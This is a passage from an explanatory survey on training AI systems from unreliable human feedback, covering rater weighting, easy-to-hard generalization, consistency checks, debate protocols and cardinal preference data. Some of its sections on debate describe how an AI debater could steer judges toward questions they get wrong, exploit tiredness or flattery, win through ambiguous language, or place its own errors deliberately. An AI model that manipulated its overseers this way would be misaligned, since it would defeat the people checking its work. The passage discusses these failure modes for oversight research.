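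Software can supply more dependable labels when it can verify each step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic logic to construct faulty solutions in which the position of the first error is known. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the step where checking fails. But a failed check doesn't always mean the mathematics is wrong. In one case, a step used a true fact about divisibility, but the translation named the fact in a form Lean's library did not accept, so the method recorded a misapplied theorem.

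Even correct checking requires a decision about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. As training continued, the number of solutions in which *LeanPRM* marked an earlier step than *ProcessBench* rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect that the different definitions caused this rise but have not tested it. Human labellers could disagree in the same way if a strict one marked a gap at step 3 and a lenient one waited for a false statement at step 6.

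### What a "no" leaves out

A rejection rules out one option without showing which of the others is good, so it helps less when there are more options. With four options, ruling out one raises the chance of guessing the right answer from 25% to 33%, and three different rejections identify it. With 1,000 options, one rejection raises the chance from 0.1000% to 0.1001%. A chatbot has far more than 1,000 possible answers, so learning that one was bad barely helps it find a good one unless it can infer what was wrong.

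Vetoes and stop decisions avoid this problem when a safe alternative is available. In Pong, the paddle could always move up, and in the off-switch game, doing nothing is always worth 0. For a car on a motorway, switching off may be worse than continuing, and an overseer who can only say "stop" cannot choose a safer action, such as pulling over.

A rejection also doesn't show how bad the rejected option was. In the off-switch game, the person stops an action worth −0.01 just as surely as one worth −1,000. Likewise, a small arithmetic slip and a misunderstanding of the whole problem get the same error mark.

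Developers who turn rejections into penalties have to choose the size of the penalty themselves, because a rejection does not include one. When Saunders and colleagues tested penalties without blocking, they set the penalty in Pong and Road Runner higher than anything a system could gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for an ordinary success. The overseers had given only yes-or-no decisions in all three games, so the right penalty could not be determined from their decisions.

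## Trusting an overseer on some questions and not on others

Another way to use an unreliable overseer is partial trust, which keeps whole judgments but relies on them only where they are likely to be right. For example, Yin and colleagues' specialists each judged only the option in their own field. Developers can also give accurate raters more weight, train only on questions that people judge well, or assume a limit on how often people are wrong and accept only conclusions that would still hold with that many errors.

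### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Suppose three physicians each say which of two answers is better. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, and their mistakes are independent. If either answer is equally likely to be better beforehand, the best way to combine the votes is to give each one a weight equal to its log odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the physician's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 90% and 0.85 for 70%. If the most accurate physician prefers the first answer and the other two prefer the second, the first answer wins by 2.20 to 1.69 and has a 62% chance of being better. Weighted votes pick the better answer 90% of the time, compared with 87% for a simple majority. If the best physician were right only 80% of the time, their vote would weigh 1.39 and the other two would win. A physician who is right half the time gets a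 weight of zero.

Developers rarely have an answer key from which to measure accuracy. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating it from the raters' own answers. The simplest case, with three raters and two options, shows why this is possible. Two independent raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

In the example, the best physician agrees with each of the others on 66% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 58%. The left side is therefore 0.32 for each pair that includes the best physician and 0.16 for the remaining pair. Multiplying the two values of 0.32 and dividing by 0.16 gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the best physician's accuracy is 90%. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, so the method requires assuming that raters are usually better than chance.

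Dawid and Skene's full method allows for more options and for raters who lean towards particular answers. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's votes with the current guess.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is.

Shared errors defeat this method because they look like accuracy. Suppose the two less accurate physicians always make the same mistakes because they rely on the same outdated guideline. They always agree with each other, while each still agrees with the best physician on 66% of questions. The same calculation then estimates that each of the pair is 100% accurate and the best physician is 66% accurate. The weighted vote follows the pair every time and is right 70% of the time instead of 90%. Collecting more votes would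 not help, since the agreement rates in this example are already exact. Overseers may well share errors, because human biases can produce systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*.

### Reliability weights in chatbot training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons of chatbot answers. Their system, RGPO, estimates how often each annotator votes for the first answer, the second answer or a tie, given the true result. It then infers the most probable result for each pair and discards the ties. During training, it multiplies the penalty for each remaining pair by

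½ × (1 + tanh(s/λ))

Here s is 0 when the annotators split evenly, after allowing for their reliability, and 1 when they all agree. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and λ controls how quickly. With λ = 1, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. The weight never falls below one half, so a pair that splits the annotators evenly still has a considerable effect on training.

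The researchers used 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators from the MultiPref dataset and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often the systems trained on MultiPref beat an older GPT-4 model, according to an AI judge and after adjusting for length.

| Training method | Llama, without RGPO | Llama, with RGPO | Qwen, without RGPO | Qwen, with RGPO |
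|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |

RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons across both datasets and three measures of quality, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from inferring the results. With DPO on the Llama model, removing this step lowered the score from 38.3% to 35.8%, while removing the training weights lowered it to 37.5%.

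RGPO also produced many more ties than the ordinary way of combining votes (29% instead of 12% on MultiPref), so part of its effect was to leave more doubtful pairs out of training. A simpler way of discarding doubtful pairs, dropping those that annotators said they were least confident about, scored only 36.1%.

The HelpSteer2 results are weaker evidence that RGPO identifies reliable people. The dataset does not include annotators' identities, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list as a substitute. They found consistent differences between positions, but one position may combine votes from many people. Even with identities, the method would measure reliability by agreement with an inferred consensus, so an expert who notices a mistake that everyone else misses would look unreliable.

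A single accuracy figure per person also doesn't show that people know some subjects better than others. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the open question of whether developers could use raters' confidence to give less weight to particular answers, as well as to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Training on questions that people can judge

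If people are reliable on easy questions but not on hard ones, a developer can train a system only on the easy questions and hope that what it learns carries over. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this often worked surprisingly well. They sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and compared training on easy questions with training on correctly labelled hard ones. To judge success on hard questions, they calculated

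share of the benefit recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after that kind of training. For example, if a system scores 60% untrained, 78% after easy training and 80% after hard training, easy training has recovered 90% of the benefit. In some of their tests, easy training did as well as hard training. Hase and colleagues add that it can even be the better choice in practice, since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

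A system may also learn to judge hard answers from easy examples, even if it cannot learn to produce them that way. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a reward model trained on the three easier levels of a five-level set of mathematics problems scored solutions to problems from the two harder levels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward model by reinforcement learning reached 34.0% on a test of 500 problems. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when the reward model picked the best of 1,024 solutions.

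Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 AI models on each of six question sets. Their formula, taken from educational testing, has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model but compares an AI model with a question instead of comparing two answers. They divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most with groups of similar difficulty. When models trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. Across the question sets, models sometimes did worse than before training when the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty.

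These experiments don't directly test training on what people find easy, because difficulty for AI models was only weakly related to difficulty for people. The strongest correlation with any human-based measure was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics set, and many were close to zero or negative. Questions that are easy for people are therefore spread across most levels of difficulty for a model, which could explain why Hase and colleagues had better results. The training groups were also small, with about 130 problems each for GSM8K. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers and did not test whether a reward model trained on easy problems can judge hard ones.

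Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a more extreme version of easy training. They trained a probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. They used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored the safe sequence above the malicious one in 87% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so in only 67%.

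All these studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see when training on easy questions failed. A developer who trains on easy questions because nobody can judge the hard ones doesn't have that check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect this problem in AI safety research itself, which includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. They point out that developers would have to predict how training will carry over to such tasks, because they cannot measure the result directly.

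### Mixing a few good labels with many poor ones

For many hard questions, a developer can afford only a few good labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between expensive labels that are correct and cheap labels that are often wrong. In their main experiments, a good label cost a notional $1 and a cheap label, from a small AI model, cost $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The table shows the best mixture at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no tasks.

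| Budget | Share of labels that are cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, which splits the money about evenly. The model learns what the task is from the cheap labels, but each additional one helps less, so eventually the money is better spent on correct labels. At larger budgets, there are enough good labels for the model to learn the task without the cheap ones.

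A developer can also use the good labels on the questions about which the model is least certain after the first stage. When Mallen and Belrose did this with a budget of $257, accuracy was 79% instead of 77%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Adding two examples to each prompt helped more at some budgets, raising accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. Larger models needed fewer labels, so the budgets at which mixing helps will probably shrink as models improve.

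The results may not carry over to human overseers, because an AI model made the mistakes in the cheap labels. If people's mistakes follow a pattern that is easier to learn, cheap human labels could do more harm than these did. The good labels would also have to cover the kinds of question people get wrong, or the second stage of training would not correct those mistakes.

### Noticing contradictions

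People can sometimes see that two answers conflict without knowing which is right. Suppose a system says two drugs are safe together, but when someone asks again in different words, it says patients should never combine them. A reader with no medical training can tell that at least one answer is wrong. If the reader finds contradictions in 12 of 100 such pairs, at least 12 of the 200 answers must be wrong, an error rate of at least 6%. A system with no contradictions could still have any error rate, because it may make the same mistake in both answers.

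Training methods can check for some contradictions automatically. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a probe on pairs of opposite answers to the same question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". If the probe gives them probabilities P(yes) and P(no) of being true, the penalty is

[P(yes) − (1 − P(no))]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]²

The first part is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second discourages answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 have a penalty of 1.45, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a penalty of only 0.01. But 0.1 and 0.9 also have a penalty of 0.01, so a probe that gets every question backwards is just as consistent as one that is always right. The developer needs some outside knowledge to tell them apart.

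A probe can also be consistent about something other than truth. If each prompt mentions a character who agrees with one of the solutions, a probe that tracks the character's agreement gives opposite values for opposite answers and satisfies the formula perfectly. When Canavan and colleagues added such a character to mathematics problems, the accuracy of most methods they tested fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompts asked whether politicians' statements were true, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Probes trained on easy questions had the same problem. The methods' answers were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

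*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that a language model can predict from the other labels in the set. On one task, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time on that task, although their labels were perfectly consistent. The method failed when the model had no basis for inferring the goal. The researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun, and consistency among judgments of poetry could not reveal that preference.

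### Assuming a limit on human error

A different approach assumes that people are usually right, without trying to find out where they are wrong. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute worked out a version of this idea for AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a person judges the outcome. Each system can attack one weak step of the other's argument at a time, until the dispute comes down to a question simple enough for the person to judge.

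Debate already makes some use of contradictions. UK AISI describes an experiment in which debaters could win by using ambiguous language. To prevent this, the researchers proposed cross-examination, which lets one debater ask a copy of the other from earlier in the debate what a term meant. If the copy's answer conflicts with the current argument, the judge can see the conflict without knowing anything else about the subject.

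Cross-examination doesn't help if the person gets the simple questions wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In a debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may change the human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, and Alice wins only if her claim still holds with those answers changed.

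For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's claim depends on a majority of 500 separate human judgments, and 400 support it, Bob can reduce the support to 300, which is still a majority, so Alice wins. If the claim depends on a chain of five judgments that all have to be right, Bob needs to replace only one. Alice would need at least 101 such chains, with no question in common, to be sure that one remains intact.

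This protects against false claims because Bob can use the replacements to correct people's mistakes. If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, Bob can correct them all, and any claim that correct answers don't support will fail. But Bob can also replace correct answers, so some true claims will fail, including claims that people's own mistakes have already weakened. In the example, if the correct answers support a claim by 400 to 100, human errors could reduce the support to 300 and Bob could reduce it to 200, so Alice would lose. A true claim is certain to survive only if it can withstand twice the assumed fraction of errors.

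The analysis also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but a real Bob might not know which answers are wrong. Bob also can't write down in advance which of an enormous number of answers to replace, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, Cliff decides whether Bob may replace it. The developer resets Cliff after each question and uses a random sample of questions to check that Cliff doesn't allow too many replacements. But Cliff would have to plan for the whole debate at the start, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

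### Which questions the limit covers

The assumption that people are wrong on at most 1% of questions means little until someone specifies which questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters ask. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, debaters could steer towards that 1%, and the judge would be wrong nearly every time. UK AISI raises a similar concern about the AI systems' errors. Learning theory usually treats these errors as random, but in the worst case an advanced system could control where they occur.

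Developers can observe which questions debaters ask, but they may not know how common different questions are in ordinary life. In either case, the limit on human error remains an assumption. Commenting on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers.

Irving offered two replies. The first was that, for some questions, a team with more time and expertise could check a sample of ordinary human answers. This would reveal mistakes from haste or ignorance, but would miss any that the experts share. The second was to raise ε until the system stops being useful for a given purpose, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this is not ideal. The method finds the largest error rate at which the system is still useful, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate. If ε is 1% but people are wrong on 3% of questions,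 the guarantee does not hold.

Roger Dearnaley objected in another comment that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and manipulation tends to push their mistakes in a particular direction. A debater that understood this could try to create the conditions in which the judge is most likely to be wrong.

### Which conclusions can survive

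Dai also doubted that many interesting claims would survive. In Dai's analogy, the debate is about whether a particular program will ever stop, and the judge can answer that question for any program. The relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can replace every one of them. The same could happen with ordinary subjects. If questions about drug interactions make up 0.5% of what people normally ask and ε is 1%, Bob can replace every answer about drug interactions, and no claim that depends on them will survive. Irving's reply concerned how to choose ε and did not address this example. Developers could set a separate limit for each subject, but they would then need a reliable error rate for each one.

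Later work gives a more precise account of which arguments can tolerate errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, no more than half support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from the two-thirds, and the chance of finding a false one is at least

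(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to single errors, and Alice loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise Bob picks one of Alice's supporting claims, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way until a person can judge it.

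They measure an argument's sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. In a debate of d rounds, Bob has at least one chance in ρᵈ of exposing a false claim. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking every paper at every round would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better without some knowledge of how human judgments are related.

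Their proof treats the person's final judgment as correct, so it protects against Alice's errors more directly than against the judge's. An earlier protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), has an equivalent requirement called stability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable. Instability therefore doesn't cause false answers, but the protocol would be of little use if many important questions had only unstable arguments. The sketch also assumes that human judgments are reliable on the questions that matter.

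*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a robust conclusion can also be checked with only one AI system. When a calculation uses many human answers and its result would stay the same if any fraction ε of them changed, a person can check a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. If at least 1% of the answers that the AI system reports are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one, however many answers there are. The full protocol also has to confirm that the system asked the right questions and calculated the result correctly.

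The fraction refers to the answers used in that one calculation, so Bob's ability to replace every answer on a narrow subject is no longer a problem. Chen and colleagues argue that this robustness is a natural requirement, because a result that depends on a few fallible human answers means little. They suggest that developers could often achieve it by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

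## Where strength of preference is needed and how it can be collected

Asking several people and taking the majority makes a comparison more reliable, but it doesn't show how much the comparison matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on the other two.

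| Prompt | Better model | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

Comparisons favour B by two to one, but the values favour A by 100 to 0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only comparisons between responses can always pick the model a developer prefers. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better response to one prompt, and the second model gives the better response to the other.
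2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers the first model. The other cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second model.
3. The two developers give identical comparisons, so a method that sees only comparisons must choose the same model for both.
4. That choice is wrong for one of them.

More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would be identical too. The proof assumes that comparisons contain no random error. It shows that every method fails for some preferences, but not how common those preferences are.

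The problem arises only when improving one response makes another worse, which seems to happen in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average penalty fell, but for 27 comparisons it ended higher than it started. Mislabelled comparisons or overfitting could have caused some of those increases.

### Strategies that are rarely best but never bad

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) worked out how large the loss can be. They treat a language model as a collection of m strategies that it learned before preference training, such as answering directly or checking every step. Preference training then changes only which strategy the model uses for each question. The model can't predict exactly which strategy suits each question, so it has to use the same one for many questions. Choosing that strategy is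 like an election in which the questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

Standard preference training ranks candidates in the same order as a voting rule called Borda count. With m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. The candidate with the most points wins. A candidate's points equal the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters. If people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model also gives higher values to candidates that win more comparisons.

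Zhao and colleagues give an example with three strategies and three questions. With illustrative values, it looks like this:

| Strategy | Easy question | Another easy question | Hard question | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Answer carefully | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Search exhaustively | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Answering carefully has the highest total value, but it isn't the best strategy for any single question. Answering directly beats it by 0.1 on each of the two easy questions and loses to it by 0.8 on the hard one. Comparisons count only wins and losses, so answering directly wins two to one and ranks first. A strategy that is rarely best but never bad therefore tends to lose, because each small loss counts as much as a large win.

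Other ways of using comparisons can't solve this in general. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for any starting model and any training method, there are values for which the best available model is worth on the order of √m times as much as the trained one. This holds even if the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons and can choose which ones to collect during training. The result requires that there be far more possible questions than strategies, and that the model can't distinguish the questions finely enough to give each its ideal strategy. Voting theorists call the ratio of the best achievable value to the value achieved *distortion*.

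A simplified version of the proof with 100 strategies shows where the square root comes from. Divide the questions into ten equally common groups that the model can't tell apart, each with its own favourite strategy. However the model divides its time among strategies, it must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that only the group with this neglected favourite cares much about the choice. For that group, the favourite is worth 1 and everything else almost nothing, while for the other groups every strategy is worth about 0.01. Always using the neglected favourite would be worth

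0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

on average, while the trained model achieves at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

The distortion is almost 6. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, it would be about 50. The comparisons would have been the same whichever group had the strong preference, so no method could have used them to work out which favourite to use.

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons discourage backtracking, in which a model goes back to check or redo earlier reasoning steps. In the answers they examined from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the vast majority of backtracking served no purpose. Backtracking can still be worthwhile overall, because a model can't tell exactly when it has made a mistake. But a reader comparing two correct answers may see the extra checking only as clutter.

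To test this, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal. Because both answers were always correct, the test left out the cases that would favour backtracking, where the answer would be wrong without it. The researchers also didn't train a model on these choices to measure the harm they would do. Developers could tell annotators not to penalize backtracking, but only if they already knew it was useful.

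### When people disagree

Strength of preference also matters when people want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. The chance that someone chooses one answer over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number k. The larger k is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more.

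Suppose k is 10. For 32% of people, answer A is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the other 68%, A is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other answer 73% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Yet A is worth 0.32 on average, and each other answer is worth 0.07. If each person makes just one comparison, no training method can distinguish A from the other answers.

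The cause is the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which flattens as differences grow. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves each person's vote only about twice as far from 50–50. Gölz and colleagues proved that, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 when k is 1 and 5 when k is 10. As with signs, more reliable choices make strength harder to recover.

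Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by training toward a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. Ordinary training from human feedback and DPO do worse. For large k, their worst-case distortion is at least about k, and it can grow exponentially with k if the policy has to stay close to its starting point. This happens because a single set of values can't fit everyone's comparisons, so the reward model fits the most common pairs best. If the starting policy rarely gives the answer that appears in most comparisons, training must select among other answers, whose relative values the reward model gets wrong.

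Gölz and colleagues point out that public chatbot rankings can have the same problem. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks, so its top-ranked chatbot could be worth much less to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### Recovering strength from order

Each of these results rules out certain kinds of data, and there are three main replies. One, explained earlier, is that random errors reveal strength of preference if they follow a known formula. In Gölz and colleagues' model, this works if a developer collects many choices from the same person.

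Zhao and colleagues respond that developers can't usually check the formula, and that a small change to it can remove the information they need. In one variant, the chance of preferring A to B is

value of A / (value of A + value of B)

Answers worth 1 and 0.5 then produce the same 67% preference as answers worth 0.02 and 0.01. The frequencies show which answer is better and by what ratio, but not how much the question matters. With this formula, the worst-case loss is even larger, of order m.

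A second reply is that people could reveal strength of preference by ranking whole models instead of single responses. Comparing models would settle the opening example directly. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer has consistent preferences among all possible models and random mixtures of them, those rankings determine how much each response is worth relative to the others. But they estimate that one person might need weeks to decide which of two general-purpose chatbots is better.

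Gambles work in a similar way. Suppose the developer is choosing between a guaranteed style improvement worth 0.2 and a 1% chance of correcting the medical error. The gamble is worth 1% of 100, or 1, so the developer should take it. If the chance falls to 0.2%, the two options are equally good, which shows that the correction is worth 500 times as much as the style improvement. Each answer is only a choice between two options, but people may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Whitfill and Slocum leave gambles to future work.

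People can also rank comparisons by how much they matter. An overseer could say whether correcting the medical error matters more than improving the style, without saying by how much. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine all the values except their zero point and unit of measurement. Comparisons can therefore show how strong a preference is, but only if they include trade-offs between questions or between differences.

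The third reply is that the worst cases may be rare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and always let the higher-rated coffee win. The theoretical limit on distortion is infinite in this setting. They trained policies that choose each coffee with some probability, and compared the value of these policies for six overlapping groups of people with the value of the best fixed policy for each group.

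With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A method that could choose differently for different groups reduced this to 1.08. An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often had a distortion of 1.12. Training one policy for everyone raised the average value across the population but lowered it for several groups.

These losses are far smaller than the theory allows. However, a bad coffee matters far less than a dangerous medical error, and a rating scale with a fixed top and bottom can't record a difference 500 times as large as another. The researchers also kept every policy fairly close to equal probabilities, which limited how badly any of them could do. Brodkey and colleagues proved that distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it. Strength of preference therefore matters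 least where people agree about what is best.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists often measure how much people value something by asking for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get it. Whitfill and Slocum applied this to chatbot responses. Five labellers read pairs of responses, picked the better one in each pair and stated the most they would pay to have it instead of the other. For some pairs, they instead stated how much the improvement was worth relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgments. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgment roughly 6–10% slower, but the researchers did not measure this.

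The amounts can vary widely. In one case with a high amount (6.34), one response explained common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. In a case with a low amount (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family", and one was a little more formal and informative.

People differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for a labeller who doubles every amount, but not for other kinds of miscalibration, such as naming similar sums for small and large improvements.

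Their training method, Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), measures the value of a response in the same way as DPO but uses a different penalty:

(value of preferred response − value of other response − amount)²

Suppose the gap between the two values is 0.5. If a labeller would pay 2, the penalty is 2.25 and training widens the gap. If the labeller would pay only 0.1, the penalty is 0.16 and training narrows it. DPO would widen the gap in both cases.

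The first experiment tested whether the amounts help to choose between models. Each pair of models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which whole model they preferred. The researchers then used CDPO or DPO to set a single number that controlled each model's weight. In 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods chose different models in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as right when a labeller had no preference.

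This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts contain useful information, but the difference may look larger than it is, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results. The result also shows that simple comparisons can do well, since DPO was right five times out of six without using any amounts.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers. CDPO was trained on the exact difference between two responses' scores, while DPO was trained only on which score was higher. CDPO reached a 50% higher average score and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. This shows how useful perfect measurements of preference strength would be, but people can't provide them.

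The third experiment used the real amounts to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the response that labellers preferred in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each difference was and judged whether it concerned substance or style. The last row shows how often each chatbot beat an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user questions.

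| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on pairs with large amounts and on substance, while DPO did better on style, which is the shift Whitfill and Slocum intended. But across all pairs, both methods were barely better than chance, so neither had learned much about which responses people prefer. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more often, but that is only two extra wins per hundred questions. Whitfill and Slocum report no margin of error for this result.

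The results also depended heavily on β, the setting that controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%. With β at 0.25, both did so in only 34%, which is worse than guessing. CDPO matched or beat DPO at all three settings when pairs were unweighted and beat it when they were weighted, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the results varied so much with β.

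Whitfill and Slocum also use the amounts to argue that the Bradley–Terry model measures strength badly. A model trained with CDPO predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO. This shows that a model can learn to predict the amounts, but CDPO had an advantage because only it was trained to do so. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the amounts don't follow the logistic curve they expected from the Bradley–Terry model. That is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry describes the random error in judging a given pair, not how many pairs have large or small differences.

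Labellers never had to pay the sums they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but that research didn't involve chatbot answers. In a small test, labellers' judgments agreed only about 67% of the time. Asking about money also wouldn't reveal how much a dangerous medical error mattered if labellers failed to notice it.

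### Grades as margins

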